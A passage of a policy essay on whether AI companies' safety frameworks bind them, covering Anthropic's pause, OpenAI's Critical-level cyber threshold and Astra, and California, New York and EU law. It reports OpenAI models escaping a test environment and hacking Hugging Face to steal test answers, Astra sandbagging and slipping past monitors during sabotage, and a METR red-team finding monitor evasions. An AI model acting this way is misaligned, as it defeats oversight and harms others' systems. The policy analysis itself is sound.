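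Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. It could promise, for example, that any weakening would take effect only after six months or would not apply to a model already in training, with an exception for emergencies. It could still learn from experience and drop rules that proved foolish, but it could no longer relax a standard in the same month it had to meet that standard. Nothing in the companies' case for flexibility shows that they need to be able to do that.

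### A pause without a promise

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of building a model. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. No incident had prompted it. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up.

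Nothing in the policy clearly required the delay. Anthropic had declared on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, but the steps it had planned for that point were security research, closer monitoring of its own work, more testing and more reporting. Its commitment to wait when it leads depends on clear evidence that no competitor is close, and Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

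Anthropic chose to pause nine months after it gave up its promise to do so, which is good evidence for the companies' side. The pause was also hard to predict. In October, Mowshowitz had taken the investor filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

A promise would have told people beforehand what Anthropic was waiting for. Amodei wrote that the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security", but the policy did not define that standard, so Anthropic chose when to begin the delay and will choose when to end it. If the policy had defined the standard, the delay would have lasted until Anthropic met it, and rivals deciding whether to slow down too could have known what to expect.

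A promise might also have produced a longer delay. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, thought Amodei's essay was a step in the right direction but did not go far enough. In the group's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China. Amodei considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

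Under the old policy, as Karnofsky understood it, Anthropic might have had to wait years until it could keep state-backed hackers out. It could have avoided the wait by invoking the escape clause or changing the policy, and in February it changed the policy. A stricter promise would have made a difference in November only if Anthropic had been unable to withdraw it. Amodei now wants federal legislation to cover the pace of frontier development, which would set at least some rules that his company couldn't change.

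## Whether the frameworks have bound anyone, in practice and in law

Anthropic's activation of its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 is the best example so far of a framework changing what a company did. Anthropic had described the safeguards in advance, and its policy required them unless the company could show that a model did not need them. It could not show that for Claude Opus 4, so it released the model on 22 May with protections against misuse and theft, although it had narrowed the theft standard eight days earlier.

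OpenAI faced a harder case in August 2026, when it had a model, Astra, that might meet its highest threshold for cyberattacks. Its framework contained little about that level beyond a statement that OpenAI would stop.

### A promise to halt

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" in either case until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet "a Critical standard".

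OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of example safeguards for the High level. It offered nothing similar for the Critical level, as AI Lab Watch noted at the time, but it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), several experts said the models seemed to have already reached the Critical level, in which case OpenAI should have halted their development.

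Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought so too "on a plain reading", but conceded that OpenAI could dispute it because the flaws the models used might not cover "all severity levels". His doubt applies only to the first route to Critical. On the second, the dispute would be over how well defended Hugging Face was and how new the attack was. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. It later called Astra, which had no part in the hack, its first Critical model, implying that the other two had not reached that level.

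### Four weeks in August

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It said so the next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security controls. These included isolated test environments, stronger protection of the model's weights and monitoring of its written reasoning. Work that met the controls continued. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, "as required" by the framework, although the word used in the framework was "halt".

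On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI also said it would "evolve" its framework, a change that Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described as a rewrite.

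OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model two days later, but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

The pause and the new monitoring placed a real burden on OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. The monitoring alone uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

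OpenAI kept developing Astra while the large run was paused, so this was not a halt in the ordinary sense. The run resumed four days before OpenAI declared the threshold met. OpenAI can fairly reply that it acted on a suspicion rather than waiting for proof. The framework calls for "extreme caution" and extra safeguards for models forecast to reach Critical, but it doesn't clearly require a halt while the company is unsure.

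Another, more lawyerly defence, which OpenAI did not make in its announcements, is that the clause requires a halt only until OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards. If the controls it listed on 7 August counted as the specification, the halt could have ended as soon as it began. But the framework also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, so a list alone would not have allowed OpenAI to continue, although this requirement again depends on what "sufficiently" means.

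### How much of the delay was about Astra

In August, OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, while telling reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Its September account linked the two-week pause to the need to secure its training systems after the incident.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI first imposed strict controls on training and testing because of the hack, then strengthened them soon afterwards when it saw that Astra might be Critical. The second step clearly led OpenAI to pause Astra work that fell short of the stronger controls and to extend its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. The hold on the large run, which was for future versions of Astra, could have come from either step.

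So the framework probably lengthened the delay, but OpenAI would probably have stopped much of its training that summer anyway, because its models had just broken into another company's systems.

### Whether OpenAI wrote the standard

None of OpenAI's three announcements uses the phrase "Critical standard". The September one comes closest, with a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require. OpenAI set itself the aims of preventing malicious users from attacking well-defended systems with Astra and of quickly detecting and containing harmful actions that the model takes on its own.

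OpenAI then reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in attempts to jailbreak it for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 per cent of cases, while Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI did not say what results it would have required, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a refusal rate of 80 per cent would have been enough.

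OpenAI's rules for internal work are more like a standard. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. Someone with access to the company's logs could check whether it followed these rules.

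The missing standard matters most where the evidence is mixed. According to the system card, Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI weighed this against its evidence that Astra is less inclined to break rules. That judgement may be sound, but a written standard for monitoring would have made it clear whether Astra passed.

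OpenAI had expected to update its framework before reaching Critical, but did not do so in time. Its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 framework, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. It has continued to show restraint without one, withholding GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

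### A condition in another column

In February 2026, OpenAI had a dispute over the High level in the same part of the framework, and this time there was a written text to argue about. OpenAI had treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, "activating the associated safeguards" (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). It had no definitive evidence that this coding model had reached that level, but could not rule this out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its cyber tests.

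The Midas Project complained within days that one of the safeguards, protection against misalignment, was missing. This safeguard is meant to catch a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. OpenAI replied that it needed this protection only for a model that also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It called its framework "ambiguous" on the point. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

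The framework has a table with separate columns for the ability, the risk it creates and the safeguards. At the High level for cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. The words OpenAI relied on, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", are in the risk column, in a passage that describes the danger that such a model could get round OpenAI's monitoring.

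The critics have the better case on the plain wording. OpenAI can argue from the requirement's purpose, since the column heading calls the safeguards "risk-specific", and a safeguard against a risk that needs autonomy might reasonably apply only to autonomous models. But the framework already allowed for that argument by listing "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that it is protected against a misaligned model. OpenAI could have accepted that the requirement applied and then tried to meet it by showing that the model lacked autonomy. That would have been difficult, since OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies.

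The complaint also has a weak point, because the requirement concerns large-scale use inside OpenAI, and releasing the model to customers would not by itself have triggered it. Whether OpenAI broke the rule depends on how much its staff were using the model, which outsiders couldn't measure.

By July, the argument about autonomy had become hard to make for OpenAI's newer models, because the ones that hacked Hugging Face had reportedly worked on their own for days. Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all training and use of models with tools, and it expanded that monitoring.

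Google had a similar dispute that February, which Gallagher describes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay for the Midas Project. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". An updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, while the model Google said the mode was running on scored 31.1 per cent. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluation of the older model still applied, then that it had done more evaluations. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such disputes before a model ships.

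### What the law adds

The law now requires companies to write frameworks in California, under the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (usually called SB 53), and in the European Union, under the AI Act. New York will soon require them too, under the RAISE Act. The EU's AI Act is mandatory, but companies can choose whether to show that they comply with it by signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

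| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must write | Public framework on thresholds, safeguards, security and governance | Similar public framework | Framework for the regulator, with measurable risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk |
| Must it follow its own text? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has signed |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
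| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act |
| Dates | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

These laws partly solve the problem of enforcement but do less to keep the frameworks stable. Under SB 53, a company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

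The American fines are also small for companies of this size. Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue at close to $20 billion a year, so it would take in $1 million in under half an hour. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of revenue, would be about $600 million, which is a much more serious threat.

The bigger limitation is that the state laws mostly enforce what a company has chosen to write. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Johnston told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The attorney general can therefore prove a violation much more easily when a company has written an exact rule than when it has promised "appropriate" measures.

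xAI shows how this works. A week after adopting its rule on the MASK honesty test in August 2025, Gallagher recounts, it released Grok Code Fast 1, whose dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent was far over the limit. xAI argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, but if it had been, the number would have made for a fairly simple case. By the time xAI dropped the number, the law had taken effect. That may not have been the reason, but the law had given xAI one.

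Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has defended SB 53's light touch. He argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should take the lead. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical rules, but doesn't think the companies should either. In American accounting, an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. The EU code moves slightly toward this model by requiring measurable tiers, but each company still chooses its own tiers.

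### Which text is enforceable

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a second document to comply with SB 53. Anthropic's appeared just before the law took effect. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than the RSP and says it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) described it as an explanation of how the company's practices "align with emerging legal requirements", and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices beyond what the law requires. The framework itself covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four risks that the EU code singles out.

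SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under that law, so this compliance document is most likely the enforceable one. The more detailed promises in the RSP and the Preparedness Framework would then remain voluntary. OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level, the clause that mattered most in August, is in the Preparedness Framework, so the attorney general probably could not have enforced it directly.

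The attorney general might still be able to enforce a voluntary framework indirectly, because SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company could be liable if it said it was following its voluntary framework when it knew it was not, but it would be much harder to hold liable if it sincerely preferred a generous reading of an unclear clause. The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint came before OpenAI had published its compliance document, and the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding. In February, the attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

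Even a compliance document can contain a rule specific enough to break. OpenAI's new one says the company will assess each new model on the four risks and assign it a tier from one to three for each. In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini found that OpenAI had published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6, the full model or Astra. OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which has no separate category for loss of control. The company said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, but in that case outsiders could not check whether it had applied the matching safeguards.

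### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, both companies began giving outside evaluators internal access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

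People in that position could answer factual questions that critics could not answer earlier in the year, such as how widely staff were using GPT-5.3-Codex or which Astra work had actually stopped. METR's October report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, gives an idea of what they might find. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the monitoring OpenAI had used in July. They found several ways for an AI agent to avoid it, and learned that reinforcement learning runs were not monitored when their testing began. OpenAI had written in August that its earlier monitoring focused especially on frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal deployments. The two accounts may refer to different runs or dates, but outsiders could not check OpenAI's account until researchers had inside access.

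The evaluators work by agreement with the companies and have no power to stop a release or impose a fine. They can determine whether staff paused a training run within 30 minutes, because OpenAI specified that number. If OpenAI has promised only to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, they can report what it did and whether they would have done more, but they can't show that it broke the promise.
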